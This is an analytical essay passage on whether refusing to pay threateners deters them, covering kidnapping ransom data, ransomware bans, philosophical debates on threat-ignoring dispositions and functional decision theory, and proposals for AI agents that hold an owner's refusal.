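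Paying for information can differ from paying a ransom, depending on who receives the money. Paying an informer who had no part in a theft makes stealing riskier, because every thief has to worry about what his acquaintances know. A fee that reaches the people holding the paintings rewards them just as a ransom would. Elhauge's test for contrived threats also applies here, and the question is whether anyone would have had this information to sell if galleries never paid for stolen pictures. For the Turners, probably nobody would have, or at least not at that price.

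The label still mattered to the Tate, because a gallery's trustees could hardly have asked a judge for permission to pay thieves, but they could ask for permission to buy information. The US government considered the same approach in 1970, when guerrillas in Uruguay were holding an American official. Jenkins describes the plan as a ransom thinly disguised as a reward for information. The guerrillas killed the official before the plan produced any result. Payers could avoid a ban that names only "ransoms" by relabelling the payment in this way, so an effective ban would have to cover any payment likely to reach the people making the threat.

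All these laws depend on a state that has authority over the payer and can punish it. That works for a family, a hospital or a gallery. A human-centred owner that is a state can pass the same law, but its officials would have to enforce it against their superiors, who could also repeal it.

### Whether refusing makes threats rarer

Refusing to give in could make threats rarer, make things worse for those who are taken anyway, and send threateners after somebody else. All three claims could be true together, but people who argue about these policies often treat them as one. The data most clearly show that people from refusing countries fare worse in captivity. The evidence that refusing makes kidnapping rarer is mixed. Threateners have sometimes moved from one kind of victim to another, but there is little sign that they choose hostages by nationality.

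*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the best statistical case for refusing. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten "concessionaires" whose governments reportedly pay. Jenkins gives the percentage of kidnappings in the paper's data that ended in a concession, with separate figures for the United States and Britain.

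| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1 | 10.7 |
| Britain | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Ten concessionaires | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Brandt and his co-authors used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events that happen at some average rate and identifies dates when that rate shifted. They then estimated how much kidnappers' earlier successes in negotiation had raised the rate. From 2001 to 2013, successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, they encouraged 26 to 57 percent more. Concessions increased the median rate by 80 percent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 percent for the concessionaires after 2008. Brandt and his co-authors conclude that the United States and Britain avoided an 87 percent increase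 by refusing to make concessions.

That last figure is an estimate of kidnappings that never happened, so nobody can check it against a count. The European results are easier to check, but they confirm each other less than they seem to because eight of the ten concessionaires also belong to the European Union group. Jenkins also points out that al-Qaeda groups in France's former North African colonies, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans, carried out some of the kidnappings after 2001. The growth of those groups during that period would have raised the European figures even if no government had paid.

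The concession rates suggest that the two policies differ less in practice than in announcements. A kidnapper who judged by the later record would put the chance of getting nothing at about 0.89 for an American and 0.76 for a citizen of a country that makes concessions. By the formula for deterrence, he would be deterred from taking the American if his loss from a refusal exceeds 12 percent of the ransom, and from taking the other hostage if it exceeds 31 percent. Only kidnappers whose losses fall between those limits should treat the two nationalities differently. These estimates are rough, since some of the American hostages came home because a foreign government had made the concession.

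Simple counts of kidnappings give less support to the view that refusal deters. Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, so there was no obvious decline after the United States adopted its policy of refusal in 1973. But with an average of eight kidnappings a year, a moderate effect would be hard to see. The kidnappers are unknown in 118 cases, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminals who wanted cash and did not care whether a government or an employer paid.

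New America's paper covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Mellon and his co-authors found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many people of each nationality were in dangerous places. Kidnappers took about 0.7 Americans per million people at home, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 per million for each of Britain, France and Italy. The low American rate doesn't show that refusing to pay deters kidnappers, because Britain also refuses and its citizens were taken at about the same rate as the French.

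Older cases suggest that giving in encourages kidnappers more reliably than refusing discourages them. When guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, the government released 15 prisoners to free him. It released 40 for the German ambassador in 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador soon afterwards. Neighbouring Uruguay refused to release anyone, and its guerrillas went on kidnapping, often for publicity. Jenkins admits to being "on soft ground" here, but the asymmetry makes sense. A concession shows kidnappers that the method works, but after a refusal they can still hope that the next government, or the hostage's employer, will give in.

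These campaigns ended because the groups responsible were destroyed, sometimes by brutal methods. Kidnapping had declined by the mid-1970s both in Brazil, which made concessions, and in Uruguay, which didn't. In the United States, families routinely pay criminal kidnappers, yet the crime is uncommon because the police usually catch the culprits. Jenkins considers the fate of the kidnappers the most important factor in reducing kidnappings. This fits the calculation for the Italian freeze, in which better policing quadrupled the sum a family could have available without becoming worth kidnapping.

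### What happens to the people taken

New America's figures on deaths are much clearer. Captors murdered 90 of the 1,185 hostages, and more than half of those 90 came from the two countries that most strictly refuse to pay ransoms.

| Nationality | Hostages taken | Murdered | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| All other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

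The gap doesn't come only from Americans falling into the hands of crueller groups. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81 percent of those from the European Union outside Britain went free, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. The closest comparison is between hostages of a single captor, ISIS in Syria, which held 16 continental Europeans and released 14 of them. It also held four Americans. It murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. Jenkins cites a similar result from Loertscher and Milton of the US Military Academy at West Point, who found in 2015 that jihadist groups had executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages.

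Some of this difference would exist whatever the American government's policy. Jihadist groups were at war with the United States and wanted revenge as well as money. Jenkins notes that non-jihadist captors murdered only 6 percent of their British hostages, compared with 32 percent among jihadists. Many of the non-jihadist captors probably wanted cash, which families and employers provided.

France offers a partial test because its policy changed while its enemies stayed the same. In 2010 President Nicolas Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after the failed raid that marked the change. But five of those twelve deaths were linked to raids. Captors murdered one hostage after the failed raid, and four more died during other rescue attempts or in reprisal for raids France had carried out or threatened. The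 French figures therefore can't separate the effect of refusing to pay from the effect of sending soldiers.

Refusing may also prolong captivity. *U.S. Hostage Policy*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, compares hostages released for ransom and finds that captors held the Americans in its sample twice as long as people of other nationalities. The thesis attributes this partly to the Americans' value as propaganda and their use in driving up ransoms for other hostages.

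An owner who cares about lives has to weigh the danger to each hostage against the number of hostages. On the estimate most favourable to refusing, a country that pays suffers 187 kidnappings for every 100 it would suffer by refusing. At the 4 percent murder rate for other Westerners, about eight of the paying country's hostages die. Of the refusing country's 100 hostages, ten die at the British rate and 18 at the American rate. Refusing therefore leads to more deaths, although 87 fewer people are kidnapped.

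This calculation attributes the whole difference in murder rates to refusal, which surely overstates the harm refusal does. If refusal accounts for less than about three-fifths of the gap between Britain and the others, it leads to fewer deaths than paying does. The calculation also leaves out people whom terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money. Existing data can't settle which policy saves more lives, because they don't show how much of the gap comes from the captors' hatred. But they are evidence against the idea that a public refusal makes hostages worthless to their captors, who then let them go.

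### Whether threats move to other victims

Argentina is the clearest case of kidnappers changing targets. Its government took a hard line on the first political kidnappings in the early 1970s. This made officials less attractive targets, but the guerrillas turned to company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies sent their expatriate managers home, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees, for whom the companies felt equally bound to pay. Argentina's guerrillas could now raise a million dollars from one company ransom, while Uruguay's had needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

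It is more doubtful that kidnappers also avoid the citizens of countries that refuse. In 2012 David Cohen, a senior US Treasury official, said that recent trends appeared to show that hostage-takers preferred not to take Americans or Britons. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary makes a similar point about Islamist groups in the Sahel and northern Nigeria, but describes the evidence as largely anecdotal. Loertscher and Milton found little evidence that kidnappers chose their victims by nationality. Kidnappers seemed to take whichever Westerners they came across, and nationality mattered only after the capture.

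If Loertscher and Milton are right, comparing countries is a poor way to test the general case for refusing. A kidnapper who can't tell an American from a Frenchman at a roadblock will take either, hoping for the one whose government pays. French ransoms therefore endanger Americans too, while the French get a little protection from American refusals. Citizens of countries that refuse would then be kidnapped no less often than others, even if a refusal by every country would end kidnapping for money. But a shared refusal is also harder to maintain, because each government can save its own citizens by paying while other countries' citizens bear part of the added risk.

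The British ransomware plan has the same difficulty with recognition. Attackers can recognise a school or a hospital, but the government has said it won't publish a definitive list of the infrastructure operators that the ban covers. Suppose an attack costs £20,000 and brings in £500,000 if the victim pays, so it is worth making whenever the chance of payment is above 4 percent. Suppose also that half of the infrastructure companies an attacker might choose are covered and never pay, while the rest pay one time in three. The attacker can't tell them apart, so he expects a one in six chance of payment from each and attacks them all. The covered companies then have to refuse payment, but refusing doesn't protect them from attack.

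Publishing the list would let attackers avoid the companies on it, but would also reveal which companies could still pay. The law firm Slaughter and May has warned that private businesses outside the ban may be targeted more. Experts whom Martin cites doubt that a partial ban would affect the choice of victims, because ransomware gangs mostly attack whatever they can get into. If they are right, the ban would divert few attacks from hospitals to private businesses.

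## The view that one can become the kind of agent that ignores threats

No higher authority can freeze a state's accounts to stop it from giving in when someone threatens one of its cities, and there might be none above a very powerful private owner either. Such an owner's refusal has to come from its own character. Some philosophers think this could work, because an owner that everybody knew would ignore threats would be as well protected as if a law stopped it from giving in. The argument that the owner will give in once somebody holds hostages assumes that it then decides afresh and considers only what it can still change. Some philosophers who defend the disposition to ignore threats reply that an agent can make itself unable to decide that way. Others go further and say that deciding that way was never rational.

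### A robbery and a desert island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined an armed robber who orders a man to open his safe and threatens to start shooting the man's children in five minutes unless he does. If the man opens the safe, the robber may still kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows it before the robber can stop him. He reels about the room, begging the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Torture doesn't work either, because he asks for more. Nothing the robber does will now get the safe open, so he may as well run.

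Parfit called this "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", because the man gets the idea from a book by Thomas Schelling. The drug gives him almost perfect credibility but makes him briefly insane, and in that state he might hurt his children himself. It works even though he takes it after hearing the threat, because this robber shoots people mainly to get something, whereas a robber who always carried out his threats would shoot the children anyway.

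Parfit's other case has a threatener of that kind. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats even when this harms him. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to set off the bomb. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. So the slave becomes a "threat-ignorer", who ignores every threat whatever the consequences. The master can see the change and knows that another threat would end in his own death, so he stops making them. One day he forgets, and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die.

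Parfit thought the slave was right to change himself, but that refusing the coconut was still irrational because it was disastrous for him and helped nobody. He called this combination "rational irrationality". If he is right, an owner can have excellent reasons to become the kind of agent that ignores threats, but no good reason to ignore a threat it actually faces.

### Gauthier's defence of acting on a good disposition

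The philosopher David Gauthier tried to close that gap in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), where he argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he explains why he found this idea attractive, then gives up part of it.

Gauthier begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, and once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by returning the help. The neighbour can see this, so he doesn't help. The first farmer would be better off if he could sincerely promise to return the help, but he can't sincerely promise what he expects to have good reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that people who judge each act only by its future consequences do worse, by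 their own standards, than people who also count what a commitment made possible.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests how far someone accepts Gauthier's view. A rich man will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink, so in the morning you have no reason to drink. Kavka thought a rational person who foresaw this couldn't form the intention, but Gauthier would drink the toxin.

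In 1984 he had applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence. If sincerely intending to retaliate was the best way to prevent an attack, then retaliating was rational even after deterrence had failed. He also accepted that Parfit's islander should withhold the coconut. An owner that had wisely committed to refusing threats would likewise be rational to keep refusing while the hostages died.

By 1994 Gauthier had noticed a difference between promises and threats. A farmer who keeps his promise to return his neighbour's help is better off than if he had never promised, because he has had the help. A person whose threat has failed is worse off than if he had never made it, and carrying it out makes him worse off still. Gauthier therefore proposed a new test, under which a person should honour a commitment only if he then does better than he would have done without it. A single failed threat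 doesn't pass, though a standing policy of making threats can, if the person gained more from the threats that worked than he loses by carrying out the one that failed. But no rational policy can include what Gauthier called an "apocalyptic" threat, whose failure would do the threatener more harm than the whole policy could do good.

Gauthier mentions a policy of resisting threats only in passing, but his test applies to such a policy. Suppose a human-centred owner's known refusal has discouraged ten threateners who would each have demanded 30, and an eleventh demands 30 anyway. Without the policy, the owner would have paid 330 in total. Leaving aside any future benefits, refusing is therefore rational as long as the threatened harm is below 330. In the earlier example, the owner would accept losing the old quarter, which it values at 100, but would pay to save the town, which it values at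 400. No rational policy could require this owner to accept the loss of the town, and a threatener who knows the history can work this out too.

Reputation gave the owner a similar limit, but an owner concerned with reputation considers only future threats. Gauthier also counts the threats that the policy has already prevented. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objects to counting those past benefits. He changes the island story so that being a threat-ignorer once saved the islander's life, which makes the disposition good for him on the whole. A rescue party has just landed, so if he hands over the coconut he will soon be free. On a test like Gauthier's, he should still refuse and die, even though the disposition will no longer benefit him.

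Gauthier could weaken his view again and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still does the agent good. The islander could then rationally hand over the coconut. But as Parfit points out, people could then also rationally break any promise they could break quickly and in secret, and Gauthier had set out to show that keeping promises is rational. The weaker view doesn't help a human-centred owner either, because pessimists about refusal already expected the owner's disposition to lapse when it became too harmful.

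Parfit also returned to the drugged man. Suppose the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so the robber needs no further proof that the man is mad. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a useful disposition, burning the manuscripts is rational, which is very hard to believe. Refusing a threat is less accidental than the burning, since refusing is the purpose of a threat-ignorer's disposition. I still think Parfit has the better argument here, because by the time the disposition is tested, it has already failed to prevent the threat.

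The dispute over the word "rational" matters to a threatener because it affects what the owner will do, since an owner that thinks its own refusal irrational will look for a way out. Parfit suggested that people might have to make themselves believe that ignoring threats is always rational, perhaps by paying hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the treatment. But a good argument could still sway someone who refuses because of an implanted belief, and the hostages' families will have such an argument when the threat is made.

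### Functional decision theory

A more ambitious theory needs no hypnotist. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the fact that two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Someone who predicts a person well is like the second calculator. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, people should weigh only what their acts cause. Yudkowsky and Soares think a person should instead choose as if she were settling what her way of deciding recommends wherever anyone works it out, including in the head of someone predicting her.

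Their main example about threats is a blackmailer with a secret that would cost her and her victim a million dollars each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays her 1,000 dollars within a day, and she can't stop it once it is running. Since she doesn't want to expose herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. The victim learns from her letter that the program is running. A causal decision theorist pays, because 1,000 dollars is less than a million, and the blackmailer chose him because she knew he would. The argument for refusing has four premises.

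1. The blackmailer acts on a forecast of what the victim will do when he reads the letter.
2. She makes the forecast by working through how he decides, so forecast and decision agree unless she makes a mistake.
3. When the victim imagines refusing, he should therefore imagine a different forecast as well, and with that forecast she would never have started the program.
4. He should choose whichever answer goes with the better outcome overall, even if he has already seen something that rules that outcome out.

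People who would pay lose 1,000 dollars and people who would refuse are not blackmailed, so someone who receives a blackmail letter should still refuse. In Kydland and Prescott's formula, a government that reconsiders its policy later ignores how that policy affects people's earlier behavior. A functional decision theorist still counts that effect after the behavior has happened, provided the behavior was based on a good forecast.

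The quality of the forecast matters a great deal. Let e be the chance that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer, D the demand and H the harm. Someone who would pay always gets the letter and loses D. Someone who would refuse gets it only by mistake, and loses eH on average. Refusing is better if

e < D / H.

For the blackmailer's victim the limit is one mistake in a thousand. If she errs nine times in ten thousand, refusing costs him 900 dollars on average and he should refuse. If she errs slightly more than once in a thousand, he should pay. The same formula gives these limits for a human-centred owner facing a demand for 30:

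| What the threatener can destroy | Harm to the owner (H) | Error rate below which the owner should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 35 | 86% |
| Monastery | 60 | 50% |
| Old quarter of a city | 100 | 30% |
| Town | 400 | 7.5% |

Functional decision theory therefore doesn't commit an owner to refusing every threat. An owner that followed it would refuse threateners who predict its response well and give in to those who predict it badly. The more it valued what was threatened, the more accurate the threatener would have to be before it refused. A threatener who predicts badly can also lower his demand. If he asks for 4 instead of 30 to spare the town, the owner should give in unless the threatener's predictions are wrong less than once in a hundred times.

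The argument doesn't apply to a threatener who threatens everyone he can reach without forecasting how they will respond, because nothing he does depends on the owner's decision. That seems to give threateners a reason not to forecast. An owner could answer that it will also refuse anyone who chose not to forecast because he expected to gain by it. But then that choice has to depend on a forecast of the owner's refusal, and it isn't obvious where the regress ends. The question doesn't arise in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, because their blackmailer fears exposure and never makes a threat without a forecast.

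### Objections from people already facing the threat

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he thought its advice on blackmail was insane. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. He is extremely reliable at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz says you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose a life without blackmail, even if people who refuse are seldom blackmailed.

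*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) sharpens the point with an example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and taking the empty right box costs 100 dollars. Long ago a predictor simulated you, and she put the bomb in the left box only because she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box even though you will burn to death, because people who would take it nearly always find it empty and save 100 dollars. By the formula for refusing, the verdict would change only for someone who valued his life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should simply take the better one.

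Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted this kind of consequence. Their agent refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, because agents who refuse lose less overall. Schwarz answers that this depends on what one compares. Among people who already have the letter, those who pay do far better. Over a lifetime, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer letters, but that depends on their environment, and someone might punish people for following functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fair comparison rewards or punishes people for what they would do, not for the theory they hold. MacAskill makes a distinction related to Schwarz's, between judging acts and judging agents, and thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares move between the two.

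Some defenders add that a very accurate prediction might involve simulating the victim, who then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her refusal causally prevents the blackmail. This is a fair answer to the bomb case, since MacAskill's predictor does simulate people, but it has little to do with kidnappers.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, a later attempt to repair Gauthier's view, also finds that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either side, and proposes choosing the theory that better serves the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality. But Schwarz's one-dollar case is less of a problem for functional decision theory in practice than it looks. If ruin would cost you a million dollars, the theory favours refusing to pay the dollar only when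 the blackmailer errs less than once in a million times. No human blackmailer predicts people that accurately, so under the theory you should pay. This answers the charge that the theory is insane, but it also means that the theory would seldom protect anyone against a small demand backed by a terrible threat.

MacAskill's more damaging objection is that someone might predict your choice from your nationality or your past behaviour, without modelling your reasoning at all. Kidnappers who judge a government by its record predict this way. Functional decision theory treats such a link as merely statistical and tells the chooser to ignore it, which removes the case for refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the prediction still depends on the agent's decision, only more weakly. But they don't say how to tell when a prediction depends on a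 decision in the way their theory requires. Until somebody does, an owner can't be sure whether the theory favours refusing a given threatener.

Schwarz prefers a simpler way to build an agent that refuses, by changing what it wants. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit to her has an ordinary reason to refuse both before and after her letter arrives, so the time inconsistency disappears. But a human-centred owner would need a lot of pride. To refuse a demand for 30 when the town is worth 400, it would have to value defiance at more than 370, nearly as much as the town. That much pride would probably also make it reject honest warnings, such as the one from the firm that really does want the monastery's valley for a reservoir.

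### Whether a good person can intend to refuse

Kavka had raised a different doubt in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978). He considered a state that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would kill a great many innocent people and by then do no good. Forming the intention seems right because it will probably prevent a war, but acting on it would be wrong. A rational and morally good leader may be unable to form the intention, because she knows she wouldn't act on it. Kavka concluded that such a leader might have a duty to try to corrupt herself, by becoming someone who would kill innocent people in retaliation, in order to prevent the attack.

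Refusing a demand seems less wrong than killing, because the threatener does the killing and the owner only fails to prevent it. Many people who would never bomb a city think it permissible to refuse a ransom. Paying can also do harm, since the money may finance the next kidnapping, so a good person can see refusal as a way to protect strangers. The threatener faces a greater moral obstacle because he has to intend the killing himself. That fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion that people with good values may be less inclined to make threats.

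But the difference between killing and failing to save doesn't completely remove the obstacle. Parents and governments have special duties to the people in their care, and a government that let a town die to save a trivial sum would have done something terrible, even though someone else did the killing. The difference also matters little to people who judge acts purely by their results. They will ask whether refusing saves more lives than it loses, and it saves none if no later threatener hears of it.

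The toxin puzzle shows that part of the difficulty isn't moral. Drinking the toxin wrongs nobody, but Kavka still thought that a rational person couldn't intend to drink it. Similarly, a mother who refuses to pay a kidnapper may be sure that refusing isn't wrong and still know that she will pay within days.

### Who could read the disposition, and when

Everyone on Parfit's island can see what everyone else is like. Parfit admitted that real people are partly opaque, and that ignoring a threat when little is at stake wouldn't convince anybody that one would ignore a threat when much is at stake. An owner that would give in to a threat against the town has good reason to ignore one against the records office, just to look like an agent that ignores threats. Threateners know this, so they learn little when it does.

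Suppose half the owners who claim to ignore threats really do, and threateners can tell the real ones from the impostors nine times in ten. An owner they judge to be real then has a credibility of 0.9. That would have stopped Alice, whose button cost 500 dollars to press, because deterring her took only 0.67. It falls just short of the 0.91 needed if the button costs 100 dollars, and well short of the 0.99 needed if it costs 10. Fragile things often cost that little to destroy, so a disposition to ignore threats protects them only if threateners are very good at detecting it.

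Parfit remarks that the slave could free himself only because his master had foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any change in the slave's character. A master who had made that threat would have kept to it, so becoming a threat-ignorer would have been suicide for the slave. Each side therefore has a reason to fix its character before the other does. If both sides fix their characters, the next threat ends in disaster, and Parfit thought that a world full of people who both fulfil their own threats and ignore other people's might be worse for everyone.

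Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agents need no binding commitments, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. That helps an owner that already reasons this way when the threatener studies it, but it is too late for an owner that has always paid and adopts functional decision theory only after receiving the threat. The threatener's prediction was based on how the owner used to reason, so unless she also foresaw the change, her prediction did not depend on the owner's decision to refuse now.

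It is also unclear whether a public body can have such a disposition. The man in the robbery had to change only his own brain. Elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that a nation's existence just consists in its citizens acting together on its territory. If so, a nation's disposition to ignore threats can only consist in what its officials and voters would do, and in the rules that decide which of them has the last word. A government can choose and train unbending people, and pride of the sort Schwarz describes can spread through a whole electorate. Governments also argue in public and keep records, which in some ways makes their dispositions easier to judge than a stranger's. But a threatener will often find that officials and voters disagree, and his threat can work if enough of them give way.

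## The view that AI agents can hold the refusal for their owners

Officials and voters may disagree about giving in to a threat, but they could hand the decision to an agent that neither group can sway. People used agents this way long before AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines someone who wants to buy a house for $16,000, although it is worth $20,000 to him and the seller knows it. If he says $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he is buying for a company whose directors have authorised only $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, she has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

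The same method can protect people from threats. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who can't open the truck. An AI agent could offer this kind of protection in far more situations, because it could manage an owner's money and negotiations and turn down every demand that counted as a threat.

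Schelling's agent must have instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and the other side must be able to see this. AI agents might meet the second condition better than human agents do, but the first is the main difficulty.

### When the threatener can't see the instructions

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players act through agents under contracts that everyone knows, they can bring about any outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. An outcome without threats qualifies, since the threatener could do better only at the owner's expense, but so does an outcome in which the owner pays. Visible instructions therefore make a believable refusal possible, but the threatener can use an agent too.

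Delegation may change nothing if the contracts are secret. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that games with and without secret contracts have the same Nash equilibria, outcomes in which each side does as well as it can given what the other is doing. His result assumes that the player and the agent have the same preferences about income and effort, and that everybody knows some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent. Where these assumptions fail, clauses written for ordinary business reasons may commit the agent by accident. For example, a firm that rewards its claims agent for keeping payouts low may also make the agent hard to extort.

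A game of threats has two Nash equilibria even without an agent. In one, the threatener makes a demand and the owner pays. In the other, the threatener expects a refusal and leaves the owner alone, so the owner never has to refuse. Economists usually dismiss the second because the owner wouldn't actually refuse if threatened. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, showed that a secret contract with an agent can make such an equilibrium credible, provided that nobody can change the contract once the game has begun. The threatener's expectation is then reasonable because the agent would refuse.

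In Koçkesen and Ok's example, one player offers another either one dollar or five dollars out of six, and both get nothing if she rejects the offer. She would accept one dollar if she played herself, but she can hire a delegate whose contract rewards him for rejecting it. The first player sees the delegate but not the contract, and he should offer five dollars if he thinks the chance that the contract rewards rejection is above four-fifths. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should think so, because nobody would pay for a delegate who only does what she would have done herself. This inference would be much weaker for AI, because an owner who uses AI agents for all its business has many reasons to send one, so a threatener who meets an AI agent learns little about the agent's instructions.

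Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe other cases in which secret delegation helps. The benefit depends on whether the agent gets incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to see the arrangement. If a threatener who can't see the instructions makes his threat anyway, failing to see them has the same effect as a mistaken forecast had under functional decision theory. An owner who faces a demand for 30 should therefore tell its agent to refuse only if threateners see the instructions more than 14 percent of the time for the bridge, or more than 92.5 percent for the town. Above these levels, even a threatener who can't see the instructions can work out that the owner must have chosen to refuse.

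An owner would like threateners to believe that an agent has the decision whether or not this is true, so just announcing it isn't enough. *Lying about Delegation* (2015), an experiment on dividing money, let participants falsely claim that they had left the decision to a third party, and the people receiving the offers couldn't check.

People seem to respect a limit they can see, at least when the stakes are small. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other could accept or reject it. If the responder rejected it, the proposer got two euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit, visibly and irrevocably, to reject any offer below a certain amount. A purely selfish responder should have demanded ten euros, but most demanded about half or slightly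 more. By the later rounds, nearly every pair in this version reached an agreement, while many pairs without commitments still failed to. The experiment did not test limits that could require someone to let hostages die.

### Agents that read each other's code

A computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read, so two AI agents might examine each other's instructions directly. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace this idea to a 1988 article by Howard and to Moshe Tennenholtz, who formalized it in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other before it acts.

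The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and betrays otherwise. The programs will cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other program would then betray. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs like this, in which neither player has reason to replace their own program given the other's.

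Tennenholtz's program is fragile because two versions that differ only in a comment would not match. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a replacement that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The chance of cooperating outright keeps the two programs from simulating each other for ever.

An owner could submit a program that never pays. A threatener's program that threatens only those who would pay will read it and do nothing. This pair is an equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing its own program. But the threatener could instead submit a program that makes the threat and carries it out if refused, whatever the other program contains. The owner's best reply is then a program that pays, and this pair is also an equilibrium. Reading each other's code lets both sides know what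 the other will do, but it doesn't determine which side gets its way.

Being able to read a modern AI system's code also doesn't mean understanding the system. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers that developers set by training, and nobody can find a "never pay" rule by looking through them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, notes that mutual transparency of this kind has not yet found practical applications. The survey suggests running the same system many times on different inputs to see what it does. A threatener could do this with a copy of the owner's agent, but he would also learn which threats it handles badly.

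### How an owner could prove what its agent will do

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys other ways for AI systems to prove their intentions. She wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. One possibility is an arbitrator, a much more capable system that several parties build together to inspect each agent on behalf of the others. Leskelä doubts that even a large advantage in intelligence would be enough for this inspection to work. No human could predict a salamander's next movement from a snapshot of its brain, and researchers still can't fully explain a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also be expensive, and it would have to keep growing as the agents it inspected improved.

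Agents could also use a chain of trust. If agent A shares many components with agent B, and B has a long history with agent C, then A and C might verify their agreements through B. This takes fewer resources, but it helps only those who have such links, and a human-centred owner may have none with a stranger who wants to extort it.

Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that such proofs worked for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them run 10 to 20 times more slowly. Sun and colleagues thought the alternative, monitoring agents and penalising those that broke their word, was inadequate where rare losses could be enormous. They also warned that a mediator who vouches for an agent can take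 bribes to lie. Even a proof that the owner is running a certain model doesn't show what that model will do when someone threatens the town.

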